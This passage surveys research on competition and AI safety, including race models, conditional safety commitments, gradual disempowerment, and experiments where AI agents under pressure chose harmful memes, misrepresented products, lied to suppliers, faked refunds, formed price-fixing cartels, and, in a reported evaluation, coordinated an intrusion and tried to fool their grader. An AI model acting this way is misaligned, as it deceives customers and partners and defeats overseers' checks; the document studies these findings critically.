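More teams make these races more dangerous, because a team that will probably lose worries less about the risks it would take if it won. Less enmity between teams makes the races safer. Surprisingly, knowledge increases the danger. When everyone's capability is known, the leader needs only enough of an advantage to discourage the runner-up, so it chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, the level of enmity. If e = 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.2 and accepts an 80% chance of disaster. Armstrong and colleagues noted, however, that secrecy makes it harder for teams to trust one another.

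These percentages aren't forecasts. If capability mattered twice as much (μ = 2), two hostile teams that didn't know anyone's capability would choose complete safety. The model also assumes a single race with one winner and no customers or regulators, whereas real developers release one model after another and can learn from their mistakes. Still, the model shows that a race can end in disaster even if every participant fully understands the risk and would rather avoid it.

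### Promises that depend on what rivals do

AI companies have long known about this problem. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of developing very advanced AI might become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. It promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful project with compatible values that came close to building such AI first.

Later commitments also depend on what rivals do, but are less reassuring. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI set out the safeguards it requires before releasing a model with dangerous capabilities, but wrote that it might adjust these requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It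 also promised to remain more protective than the other developer.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to pause if it couldn't make its models safe enough. The October 2024 version already allowed an exception if a rival was reaching the same dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards. In version 3.0, from February 2026, Anthropic separated what it would do alone from the stronger measures it recommended for the industry. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still planned to delay development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant, much as a leader in the model can take more precautions when its lead is larger.

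There is a good argument for such conditions. If a rival has already released a dangerous system, one company's restraint may prevent little extra harm, and a company that drops out loses its influence over what happens next. But every developer can use this argument. They may all be conditional cooperators, who sincerely prefer to be careful if the others are, and still end up careless because none trusts the rest. For example, if a company will keep its safeguards only if all four of its rivals do, and it thinks each has an independent 90% chance of doing so, the chance that all four will is only 66%.

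OpenAI has promised to announce any adjustment to its rules, so rivals don't have to guess whether it has relaxed them. But a company can still be wrong about a competitor's safeguards, and one that wants to move faster has a motive to judge them harshly. Several proposals to slow AI development try to replace these judgments with rules that outsiders can check.

### What customers pay for

Being careful can also be profitable. Suppose a developer earns 100 a year if it tests its products properly and 120 if it doesn't, but skipping the tests brings a 10% chance each year of a failure that ends the business. If the developer values each year's income at 90% of the previous year's, careful testing is worth 100/(1 − 0.9) = 1,000. Skipping the tests is worth 120/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or about 632, so even a selfish owner would test.

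Carelessness becomes more profitable if the chance of such a failure is below about 2.2%, or if the firm doubts that it will survive even without one. If competition leaves the firm only an even chance of lasting another year, it should value next year's income at half of this year's. Careful testing is then worth 200 and carelessness about 218, even with the 10% risk of failure. So strong competition can weaken the reward for a good reputation by making the firm's future less certain.

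*Is competition always the hero?* (Nguyen, 2026) describes two cases involving companies with valuable reputations. Analysts think Samsung rushed the Galaxy Note 7 phone in 2016 to compete with the iPhone 7. Its batteries caught fire, and Samsung had to withdraw it. Boeing built the 737 MAX to keep up with the Airbus A320neo, fitting larger engines to an old design to save about a decade of work on a new aircraft. The engines changed how the plane flew, so Boeing added software to correct this but didn't tell pilots enough about it. Regulators grounded the plane after two crashes killed 346 people. Both companies suffered heavy losses, but the prospect of such losses hadn't prevented their decisions.

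Customers are also better at protecting themselves than at protecting others. Airline passengers care about safety because they would be on the plane. Someone who buys cheap shoes isn't harmed by the child labour used to make them, and the people who chose dishonest agents in the die game profited from the dishonesty. AI developers can therefore expect customers to pay for a model that keeps their data safe and doesn't lie to them. Customers have much less reason to pay for precautions against a catastrophe that would mostly harm people who never bought the product.

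### Institutions that no longer need people

People might lose control of their future even if every AI company keeps its promises and satisfies its customers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people to function. If AI removes that dependence, voting and shopping may not be enough to keep these institutions working for people.

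Workers earn around 60% of American national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies make what people want largely because workers have wages to spend. Governments need citizens to pay taxes and serve in the army and police, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Even harmful ideas have had limits, because an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them.

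Competition gives everyone a reason to weaken these ties. A company that has people approve every decision will be slower than one that lets AI decide, and a country that relies on human officials and soldiers may fall behind its rivals. People may stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, which makes the machines more necessary. People as a whole could lose influence even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

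Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that depend on oil revenue. Their governments need taxpayers less and can use the oil money to buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. The comparison has limits, since Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. But Norway still taxes its citizens heavily, and a government funded by taxes on AI companies might not need to.

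Taxing these companies to give everyone an income would protect people from poverty, but it would leave them dependent on a government that no longer depended on their work. The companies could also use their profits to turn politicians and the public against the tax.

People might at first become much richer even while their share of wealth shrank. But AI businesses could bid against them for land and energy. If people's incomes rose by 2% a year while the price of energy rose by 5%, after 50 years they could afford less than a quarter as much energy as at the start. Rising wages might also be misleading. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate one possible path in which wages rise for some time, then collapse before machines have taken over every task.

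Cowen replied in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) that humans were never in control of these systems. A single person already has almost no bargaining power against the rest of society, yet society rarely unites to exploit anyone, apart from punishing serious criminals. He saw no reason to expect AIs to unite against humans either, since American and Chinese AIs are unlikely to collude. He expected checks and balances to last if cheap AI is widely available and many people own it.

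Cowen's argument is a strong reply to anyone who fears a conspiracy of machines, but Kulveit and colleagues describe a process that needs no conspiracy. In Shleifer's example, competition led factories to employ children without any collusion. Cowen's lone individual is also safer than he suggests, because laws protect everyone in a similar position, and most of those people still work, vote and pay taxes. His point about ownership is more persuasive. If most people owned a good share of the AI economy, they would have an income that didn't depend on their labour or the government's goodwill, though they would still have to keep their property rights.

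In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises such scenarios from a sociological perspective because the people in them hardly fight back. Kulveit and colleagues include many feedback loops that make the problem worse, but Jedlička finds none that slow it down. In reality, people who expected to lose their livelihoods would organise, and others would organise against them. As in a bank run, the expectation alone could cause an upheaval, perhaps long before machines could do what people feared. Events could then take different paths, or reverse, instead of following a smooth decline.

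Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance and expect those who profit from AI to use their growing power against it. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect a conflict, but not to expect ordinary people to win it. Much would depend on timing, because strikes and tax revolts work only while employers need workers and governments need taxpayers. If wages rise before they collapse, people may see little reason to use this leverage until they have lost most of it.

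## Experiments on AI agents under competitive pressure

Kulveit et al. and their critics disagree about an economy that nobody has yet observed. On a smaller scale, researchers can already place the same AI system in mild and harsh versions of a market and compare its behavior. In an early test of this kind, the MACHIAVELLI benchmark (2023), agents pursuing rewards in 134 text-based games sought power.

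Such experiments can address three questions: whether pressure changes what an agent does without changing the agent itself, whether training on whatever succeeds changes the agent, and whether bad conduct is profitable, which affects whether competition would spread it. An answer to one doesn't settle the others, because an agent can cheat under pressure and lose money by cheating.

### Agents threatened with elimination

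*MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque et al., 2026) tested the effect of pressure on ten language models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each agent played an investor in memes. In every round, it read about a real viral event, picked one of several memes and chose a Reddit community to post it in. Posts earned karma, a score based on votes. The study classed a meme as harmful if it used slurs, mocked people for traits such as disability or religion, presented a fabricated claim as fact, or promoted harm through humour.

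In the harsh version, an agent had to reach 50,000 karma or face elimination from the simulation, and the prompt also described a losing streak and blamed the agent for it. All ten models chose harmful memes more often in this version, by 15 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1 went from 39% to 61%, and the much smaller Gemma 3 12B went from 79% to 90%. Nobody retrained the models between versions, and harmful choices didn't become steadily more common during a run, so the agents were responding to the situation from the start rather than learning from experience.

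A follow-up with three of the models tested the sources of pressure separately. Telling agents to pursue karma aggressively didn't increase harmful choices, and neither did threatening language or a higher target alone. Adding the elimination rule in calm language raised the rate of harmful choices from 29.6% to 38.8%.

The direction of this effect is better established than its size, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 1 to 17 percentage points. Full pressure added about 10 points in the follow-up, compared with about 17 for the same three models in the main experiment. Under full pressure, GPT-5.1 chose harmful memes 33% of the time in the follow-up and 61% in the main experiment.

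Pressure also changed what the agents wrote. When models saw 92 of the memes outside the game, they called 81 of them harmful. In the market under pressure, agents mentioned harm or risk for 49 of the same memes. The second count comes from searching part of the agents' written reasoning for words such as "offensive" or "risk", so it misses any harm they recognised but didn't write down. The result still matters for anyone trying to catch misconduct by reading an agent's reasoning. When the models advised a client instead of investing for themselves, they mentioned the harm more often but recommended harmful memes 9 points more often.

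### Whether the harmful memes paid

Sakib and colleagues set the payoffs themselves. Let b be a meme's basic score. A post in the right community earns 6b, but the simulated moderators remove 30% of harmful posts, and each removal costs the agent 4b. A harmful meme therefore earns on average

0.7 × 6b − 0.3 × 4b = 3b,

while a harmless one earns 6b. Harmful memes had a slightly higher b, but not nearly enough to make up the difference. The best harmful meme was a worse choice than the best harmless joke for all 98 events. Without any removals, it would have earned about 5% more on average. Whether bad conduct paid in this market thus depended on the moderators.

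The agents knew that moderators might remove harmful posts but didn't know the scores, and they seem to have overestimated what shocking content would earn. In a tournament between all ten models, the three that chose the fewest harmful memes (22% to 23% of the time) took the top three places. The two Gemma models, which chose them about 90% of the time, came last. Sakib and colleagues calculated that nine of the ten models would have earned more if each of their harmful choices had instead scored their own average for harmless jokes.

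The ranking may partly reflect general ability, because the Gemma models are also much less capable than the winners. The link between ethics and earnings was weaker when agents played alone. Sakib and colleagues report a correlation of 0.37, but the twenty results they list give only about 0.05. Both Gemma models more than doubled their returns under pressure while choosing even more harmful memes.

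Agents chose harmful memes in 63% of rounds that followed a removal, compared with 35% of other rounds. Sakib and colleagues conclude that punishment doesn't deter agents. This comparison is weak evidence, though, because the agents with recent removals are mostly those that often choose harmful memes anyway. Raising the chance of removal from 30% to 50% was a better test, and the agents still didn't choose fewer harmful memes. A market like this could still favour careful agents if the careless ones went out of business, even if no agent learned from its punishment.

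### Training on what wins

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied what happens when developers train language models to win over an audience. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, played by another language model, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version that the majority preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They instructed the models to stay truthful throughout.

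GPT-4o then checked the messages for harm. The table gives results for the second method. A model that gained nothing from training would win 50% of contests against its untrained version.

| Task and model | Contests won | Kind of harm | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
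| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The share of campaign statements that were populist also rose, from 27% to 30% for Qwen and from 23% to 25% for Llama. Social media posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour became slightly more common for both models. The only harm that declined was Llama's disinformation on social media, even as the model's posts became more popular.

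El and Zou emphasise relative increases, which can sound dramatic when the starting rate is low. Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by 40%, from about 9 to 13 pitches out of 1,024. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, although silicone appeared nowhere in the product description.

Deception also explains little of the success in sales. Llama's win rate was 5.9 percentage points above 50%, while misrepresentation became only 0.3 points more common. Even if every additional false pitch had turned a loss into a win, that would explain only 0.3 of the 5.9 points. The rest must have come from something else, such as better writing or exaggeration that the checker didn't count as false. For Qwen on social media, additional disinformation could explain at most 3.1 of the 7.5 points. Harmful behavior can therefore spread without being the reason for success, much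 as a harmful gene can spread because it sits next to a useful one.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by traits such as age and income instead of biographies. Misrepresentation and populism rose again on average, but disinformation in elections didn't, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Qwen won 57.8% of its sales contests with this audience, while its misrepresentation rose by only 6%. With the original audience, it had won just 50.5%, and its misrepresentation had risen by 40%. So the harm depends on what the audience likes, and a higher win rate doesn't have to come with more harm.

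These comparisons are with the models before further training, so part of the change may come from training on a model's own writing, regardless of which versions the audience preferred. Comparing with a model trained on randomly chosen versions would help rule this out, as the random removals did in Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market.

### How an agent weighs the rules against the task

El and Zou's audiences rewarded only persuasion. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) examines what selection produces when the environment sometimes rewards finishing a task and sometimes rewards obeying a rule. Its evidence is a mathematical model with some experiments on small neural networks.

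Consider a lineage of copies that must all decide whether to send a document or withhold it because it is confidential. In each generation, the environment rewards the same action for every copy. A copy that took the rewarded action leaves m successors, and the others leave none. If the environment rewards the task with probability p and a share f of the copies does the task, the lineage grows by a factor of mf in some generations and m(1 − f) in others. The average logarithm of its growth is

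log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f).

This is highest when p/f = (1 − p)/(1 − f), so f = p. If the environment rewards the task 80% of the time, the lineage grows fastest when 80% of its copies do the task. With m = 2, it then grows by about 21% per generation, compared with 5% if 95% of its copies do the task. If all of them do the task, the lineage dies out the first time the environment rewards the rule, which happens after five generations on average.

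Brennan and colleagues compare three ways for an agent to make this choice. One is to pursue only the task. Selection favours this in a sandbox, a test environment where an automatic scorer checks only whether the agent finished. But a lineage of such agents dies out in any environment that sometimes rewards following the rule.

Another approach is to give the task and the rule fixed weights. This avoids immediate extinction, but a valuable enough task will outweigh the rule, even where people never want the agent to break it. For example, suppose the rule always scores 5 points, the task scores its value v, and the agent breaks the rule to do the task with probability 1/(1 + e^(5 − v)). That probability is about 5% when v is 2 and more than 99% when v is 10.

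The third way is for the agent to learn how often people reward each action, separately for each kind of situation. With enough experience, its choices approach the trade-offs that people reward, including never breaking a rule where people never approve of breaking it. Brennan and colleagues call this kind of learning socialisation when the rewards reflect human judgement.

Later training can undo an agent's learned tendency to follow a rule. Suppose an agent starts with one imaginary observation in favour of each action, then sees people reward following the rule 98 times in a row, so that it breaks the rule 1 time in 100. After 10 rounds in a sandbox that rewards only completing the task, it will break the rule 10% of the time, and after 98 rounds, half the time. An agent that remembers only its last 20 observations would break the rule half the time after just 10 rounds. Where a single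 violation would be disastrous, Brennan and colleagues recommend a built-in prohibition that later experience can't weaken, but experience can't correct such a prohibition if it is mistaken.

Brennan and colleagues motivate the model with an incident during an OpenAI evaluation in the summer of 2026. About 1,200 agents were working on cybersecurity tasks in separate environments when they found a way to communicate. Roughly 700 of them then took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Much of their activity was an attempt to understand or fool the system that graded them. A sandbox that rewards only finished tasks would favour such behaviour, but Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that the incident doesn't show how the agents acquired it.

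Agents in the model won't necessarily learn good values, because they learn whatever their environment rewards. The result that f should equal p also depends on all copies sharing the same fate. If each customer judges one copy independently, a lineage grows fastest when every copy takes whichever action customers reward more often. In an ordinary market, this mechanism wouldn't protect a rule that matters to one customer in five. It works better when a scandal or a regulator can affect every copy at once. The small neural networks illustrate how training and memory affect learning, but they don't show that large language models learn the same way.

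### Lies and cartels in the vending business

Andon Labs' Vending-Bench gives agents more freedom and more time. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, each agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers. It starts with $500 and is scored on its average final balance over five runs. Its instructions are to do whatever it takes to maximise that balance. In a second version, called the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email one another. According to an online summary titled *Andon Labs*, the Arena prompt for Claude Mythos Preview included a threat to shut down underperforming agents, much like the elimination rule in the meme market.

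Andon Labs counts lying, withholding refunds and fixing prices as misconduct. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 set a record of $8,018 in the single-player version, partly by deceiving suppliers and falsely telling a customer that it had processed a refund. According to Claude World, the model got a 40% discount after falsely claiming to buy from only one supplier, so in this case lying clearly saved it money. That version had no rival agents, so competition between agents can't explain the lies. In the Arena, the same model recruited all three of its rivals into a price-fixing cartel.

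In later tests, the agents that misbehaved most often were not the top earners. Opus 4.7 invented quotes from other suppliers and paid no refunds, but lost in the Arena to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which quoted real prices and refunded every customer. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a more honest model that earned less. The testers found less price fixing than in other recent Claude models and none of the deception. But Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 had, often left its machine nearly empty and charged too much for Coke. Honesty didn't cause these mistakes, though it may have put Opus 4.8 at a disadvantage in negotiation, where Opus 4.7 paid about half as much, perhaps partly because of its invented quotes.

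The next model was even less honest but performed no better. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose price fixing in five Arena runs, and it finished behind both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. In other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a gap that large would occur about one time in ten even if the two models were equally likely to form cartels. During one run, Fable 5 wrote that price fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and later considered proposing it as market stabilisation.

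Agents also cheat one another. In a July 2026 round, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 all bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle. According to TechCrunch, quoted by Reece (2026), Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15, then immediately cut its own price to $2.14. If three machines split 300 sales equally at $2.15, each makes $65 in profit, while a machine that charges a cent less and wins every sale makes $192. TechFeed reports final balances of about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3.

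Sol finished first, but one round is too little evidence to tell whether breaking agreements gives an agent an advantage. Broken promises are also a poor measure of harm to customers, who benefit when a cartel collapses.

An agent's reasons for behaving well may matter more than its record in one test. Andon Labs found that when Opus 4.8 declined to do something unethical, it seemed to do so out of fear of the consequences. In one case it considered whether anyone might report it for collusion, decided that the rules allowed collusion and went ahead. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had turned down collusion because it valued integrity more than short-term gains. Hendrycks's worry about AIs that merely avoid getting caught applies to restraint based on fear of consequences, which is only as reliable as the enforcement behind it.

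### From simulations to real markets

The agents know that the vending business ends after a year, so selfish agents have little reason to protect their reputation near the end. These runs may therefore exaggerate how much a lasting business would cheat. Arena customers also almost always choose the cheapest drink, so an agent known for refusing refunds probably loses few sales. Real customers can leave bad reviews or ask their bank to reverse a payment.

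El and Zou tested one result on people. Shown pairs of pitches, participants preferred those of the trained Llama model in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%, which closely matches its success with the simulated audience. But participants judged only the descriptions and never received a product. A buyer who discovers that a case isn't silicone can return it and avoid the seller in future. The experiment is therefore probably a better guide to elections and social media, where people can't return a false story, than to repeated sales.

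Courts would also change the payoffs, since a company whose agent joins a cartel could face large fines, and its managers might go to prison in some countries. The Arena lets agents report one another for unfair behaviour, but the worst penalty there is losing a game. But law works less well against conduct that is hard to prove. Andon Labs noticed that Fable 5 would lie and collude but refused to commit insurance fraud, and speculated that its limits depended on how easily others could detect an act, not on how much harm it did.

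Many of the agents also realise that they are in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a refund because the customers weren't real. It might treat real customers better, but an agent that suspects it is being tested might also behave better in the simulation than in the real world. Performance in simulations doesn't reliably carry over to the real world either. Futurism contrasted Opus 4.6's simulated profits with a real vending machine in a newsroom, which went broke when AI agents ran it.

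El and Zou's models are tiny by current standards, which adds further uncertainty. A more capable model might follow the instruction to be truthful more reliably, or deceive people more skilfully. The vending results don't show a steady trend in either direction. Andon Labs published reports on two Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, less than two weeks apart, and the models behaved quite differently. A developer's training choices may therefore matter at least as much as a model's general ability.

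The meme and vending experiments also leave out selection between models. An agent that went bankrupt in one run started the next with the same weights and as much money as its rivals. In a real market, customers and developers would copy some agents and abandon others, so a small difference in profit could matter much more over time than in a one-year vending run.

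## Whether an AI that cannot cheat survives in the market

Nothing stopped the vending agents from breaking their promises, so their partners had little reason to believe them. Hendrycks treats an AI that can't break the rules as one with fewer options. But if others can see the restriction, they may trust the AI more, and that trust may be worth more than the lost options. Economists call a visible restriction like this a commitment device. People already use many of them, such as bonds that builders lose if their work is bad and escrow accounts that hold a buyer's payment.

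### Conscience as a commitment device

Even a simple trade is a prisoner's dilemma. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bill has a blue cap and wants a red one, while Rose has a red cap and wants a blue one. Each would most like to have both. Each is better off keeping their own cap whatever the other does, so two selfish people who must decide at the same time will not trade.

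In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, the economist Robert Frank (1987) argued that a conscience can solve such problems. Someone who blushes when lying will sometimes be embarrassed, but being known to blush helps them whenever a deal requires trust.

Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The Evolution of Morality and the Role of Commitment*, explain the idea with a game. One player has €3 and can keep it or send it to a second player. If sent, the money doubles to €6, and the second player decides how much to return. A selfish second player would return nothing, so the first keeps the €3 and the second gets nothing. But if the second player would visibly feel too guilty to return less than €4, the first sends the money and ends up with €4, and the second keeps €2. The guilty player gives up €4 by returning it, but without the guilt the first player would not have sent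 the money.

A player's conscience can change how an existing partner behaves and lead others to choose that player as a partner. Neither effect requires the players to meet again.

But commitment doesn't always serve the common good. Suppose one player proposes how to divide €4, and both get nothing if the other refuses. A selfish responder would accept €1. A responder who would angrily refuse anything below €2 can expect an offer of €2, and the extra €1 comes entirely out of the proposer's share. An AI that visibly couldn't back down from a threat might extort money in the same way.

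The obvious weakness is that people can fake a conscience. Frank's answer is that emotions are reliable signals because they are hard to fake, according to Collins's (2012) summary in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*. Collins isn't fully convinced, since many psychopaths seem trustworthy. Friedman points out in *The Rational Bully* that honest people and cheats may coexist, because people check more carefully as cheats become more common.

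*Emotions as strategic signals* argues that Frank's theory depends on the philosopher David Gauthier's idea of "constrained maximization", which critics have attacked severely. Gauthier held that rational people can adopt a disposition to keep agreements even when breaking them would benefit them more. But when the time comes, they can still cheat and still have a reason to. Software could avoid this problem if its makers removed the option to cheat.

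### Programs that read each other

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, showed how software can make cooperation rational even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Each player submits a program that chooses for them and can read the other program's text. Suppose both players submit this one: "If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise, defect." Both programs cooperate, and with the payoffs used earlier (5, 3, 1 and 0), each player gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the other player's program defects and the first player gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to change. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces this program back to papers by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988.

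Tennenholtz also proved that such programs can sustain any possible outcome that gives each player at least the amount the others can't stop it from getting. Some of these outcomes are very unequal. For instance, one player might always cooperate while the other cooperates only 40% of the time, for average payoffs of 1.2 and 4.2. Each gets more than its minimum, which is 1 here, so neither gains by breaking the deal.

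The original program is also fragile, because two programs that behave identically but differ by one character defect against each other. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a sturdier design. The program cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice. When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another until one cooperates outright, which takes 19 simulations on average. The earlier simulations and the original programs then copy this choice, so both programs cooperate. A program that always defects gets cooperation only 5% of the time and earns 1.2 on average, much less than the 3 it would earn from mutual cooperation.

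*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) notes that this design works even if nobody can interpret the other program's code. But with three players, each simulation starts nearly two more on average, so the number of simulations can become unmanageable. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) instead presents programs that look for a mathematical proof about what the other program will do. These programs can cooperate without being identical, and they never cooperate with a program that defects.

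Real AIs may know only part of how other AIs work. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) simulated prisoner's dilemmas and found that more transparency allowed more cooperation in equilibrium and led selection to favour more cooperation. They see this partly as a warning, because AIs meant to check one another could use the same transparency to collude against people.

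### An AI that can only cooperate

All these programs protect themselves against a program that always defects by defecting too. An AI that can't cheat lacks this protection. In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, Wallice Ao and Jiabin Wu model what happens to people who use such an AI.

People meet at random and play a single prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs. Selfish people care only about these payoffs. Conditional cooperators also get a bonus b from mutual cooperation, in the form of satisfaction, not money. If b is 3, mutual cooperation is worth 6 to them, more than the 5 they would get by cheating a cooperative partner. Nobody can see anyone else's type.

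Without AI, suppose a conditional cooperator expects a partner to cooperate with probability p. Cooperating is worth 6p, and defecting is worth 5p + (1 − p). Cooperating is at least as good if

6p ≥ 1 + 4p, or p ≥ 1/2.

Selfish people always defect, so p can't be higher than the share of conditional cooperators. If conditional cooperators make up less than half of the population, everybody defects and gets a payoff of 1. The outcome is therefore the same whether 40% of people would like to cooperate or nobody would.

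Now suppose everyone acts through an AI, which their partner can identify before they play. An unconstrained AI can cooperate or defect, while a "moral" AI can only cooperate. "Moral" here refers to this restriction, and the AI needn't have any values of its own.

Let x be the share of conditional cooperators. The first of them to adopt a moral AI gets 6 from every other conditional cooperator, because they no longer fear defection, and 0 from every selfish person. The adopter's average payoff is therefore 6x, compared with 1 for someone who keeps an unconstrained AI, so adopting is better if x is above one sixth. When x is between one sixth and one half, the moral AI produces cooperation that wouldn't otherwise exist.

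Not every conditional cooperator adopts it, because the benefit shrinks as others do. Let a be the fraction of them who have adopted it. Against another adopter, a conditional cooperator gets 6 with either AI. Against a conditional cooperator who hasn't adopted it, the moral AI raises the payoff from 1 to 6, and against a selfish person it lowers the payoff from 1 to 0. The gains and losses balance when

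5x(1 − a) = 1 − x, or a = 1 − (1 − x)/(5x).

If x is 40%, a is 1 − 0.6/2, or 70%. Selfish people never adopt the moral AI in this model, because they would lose more by giving up the chance to cheat than they would gain from being trusted. The table shows what each group earns without the bonus.

| Group | Share of population | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators with moral AI | 28% | 1.20 |
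| Conditional cooperators with unconstrained AI | 12% | 1.56 |
| Selfish people | 60% | 2.12 |

Users of the moral AI get 3 from the 40% who are conditional cooperators and nothing from the rest, an average of 1.20. Conditional cooperators with an unconstrained AI get 3 from the 28% who use the moral AI and 1 from everyone else, an average of 1.56. Selfish people get 5 from that 28% and 1 from everyone else, an average of 2.12. Since 70% of conditional cooperators use the moral AI, conditional cooperators average 0.7 × 1.20 + 0.3 × 1.56 = 1.308.

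Both types earn more than the 1 they would get without the moral AI, but the selfish type gains more. Ao and Wu assume that whichever type earns more becomes more common, so the share of conditional cooperators falls. At 20%, only a fifth of conditional cooperators still use the moral AI, and conditional cooperators earn 0.984 on average, slightly less than they would without it. Their share keeps falling towards one sixth, where demand for the moral AI disappears. Everyone then defects and earns the same, so selection stops. Without the moral AI, the share would have stayed at 40%.

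The share of conditional cooperators can also decline without AI if it starts above a half. If they cooperate, selfish people exploit them until their share falls to a half and cooperation collapses. The moral AI lets the decline continue to one sixth. Stronger cooperative feelings lower the end point further, because people who value cooperation more will accept more exploitation to get it. With b = 7, the share would fall to a tenth.

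### Hidden restrictions and restrictions that fail

Partners may not always know which AI they are dealing with. If they can identify it only half of the time, the first adopter of a moral AI gets 6 only from conditional cooperators who recognise it. Its average payoff is then 3x, so adoption is worthwhile only if x is above one third. Demand for the moral AI ends sooner, and twice as many conditional cooperators remain. In this model, better visibility increases cooperation at first but eventually leaves fewer people who want to cooperate. The result holds as long as partners identify the AI more than a third of the time.

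Restrictions can also fail. Suppose a moral AI leaves its user free to defect 20% of the time, and partners know this but can't tell when it happens. Conditional cooperators will still cooperate with it, because they need only a 50% chance that the other side will cooperate. The first adopter gets 6x on average when the restriction holds, and 5x + (1 − x) by defecting when it fails. Adoption is now worthwhile if x is above one seventh. A slightly unreliable restriction is therefore more attractive to users than a perfect one, and the share of conditional cooperators falls further before users abandon it. With these payoffs, this holds for failure rates below one third.

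The model assumes that nobody can fake the moral AI's label. In the 40% example, a selfish person who displayed the label while using an unconstrained AI would get 5 from every conditional cooperator and average 2.6 instead of 2.12. Many others would have reason to do the same. Once more than half of the labels were fake, conditional cooperators with a free choice would stop trusting them.

Today's standards don't prevent this. Agent2Agent, a protocol for communication between AI agents, requires each agent to provide a card that lists its provider, version and abilities, but the card doesn't certify any restrictions on the agent's behaviour. Actual products also fall between the two kinds of AI in the model. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, set some rules that users can't override but let users adjust other behaviour.

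### The right to refuse a partner

People can usually walk away from a deal they don't trust. When Ao and Wu add this option to their model, there is an equilibrium in which everyone, including the selfish, adopts the moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who hasn't. In an example where both sides get 0.5 if either refuses, everyone who uses the moral AI gets 3, while anyone who switches to an unconstrained AI is always refused and gets 0.5. Nobody exploits anyone, and the share of conditional cooperators does not change.

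Worse equilibria are still possible. In the 40% example, one in six users of an unconstrained AI is a conditional cooperator. A conditional cooperator with a moral AI who accepts one of these users as a partner therefore has a one-in-six chance of getting 6. That is an expected payoff of 1, compared with 0.5 for refusing. If all conditional cooperators with moral AIs reason this way, they accept every partner, and selfish people keep exploiting them as before.

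Refusal can put conditional cooperators at a disadvantage even where nobody would otherwise have adopted the moral AI. Suppose conditional cooperators make up 10% of the population, all use the moral AI, and refuse to deal with anyone else. They earn 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.75 on average, while selfish people, who deal with one another, earn 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.95.

A selfish person therefore gains by using the moral AI only if enough other people use it. If a fraction y of the population uses it and refuses to deal with anyone who doesn't, a selfish person earns 3y + 0.5(1 − y) by joining them and 0.5y + (1 − y) by staying out, so joining pays when y is above one sixth. A few scattered users could not reach this threshold, but a large marketplace probably could by requiring all its traders to use a moral AI.

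An AI with a conditional restriction would need fewer users to start with. Much like Tennenholtz's program, it could be required to cooperate with any AI under the same restriction and defect against all others. If users of unconstrained AIs defect against one another, a selfish person who switches to this AI gets 3 from its other users and still gets 1 from everyone else, so switching benefits them as soon as there is one other user. But the AI cheats outsiders, including honest people who use another product. Refusing to deal with outsiders would be kinder, but its users would lose the 1 they get from mutual defection.

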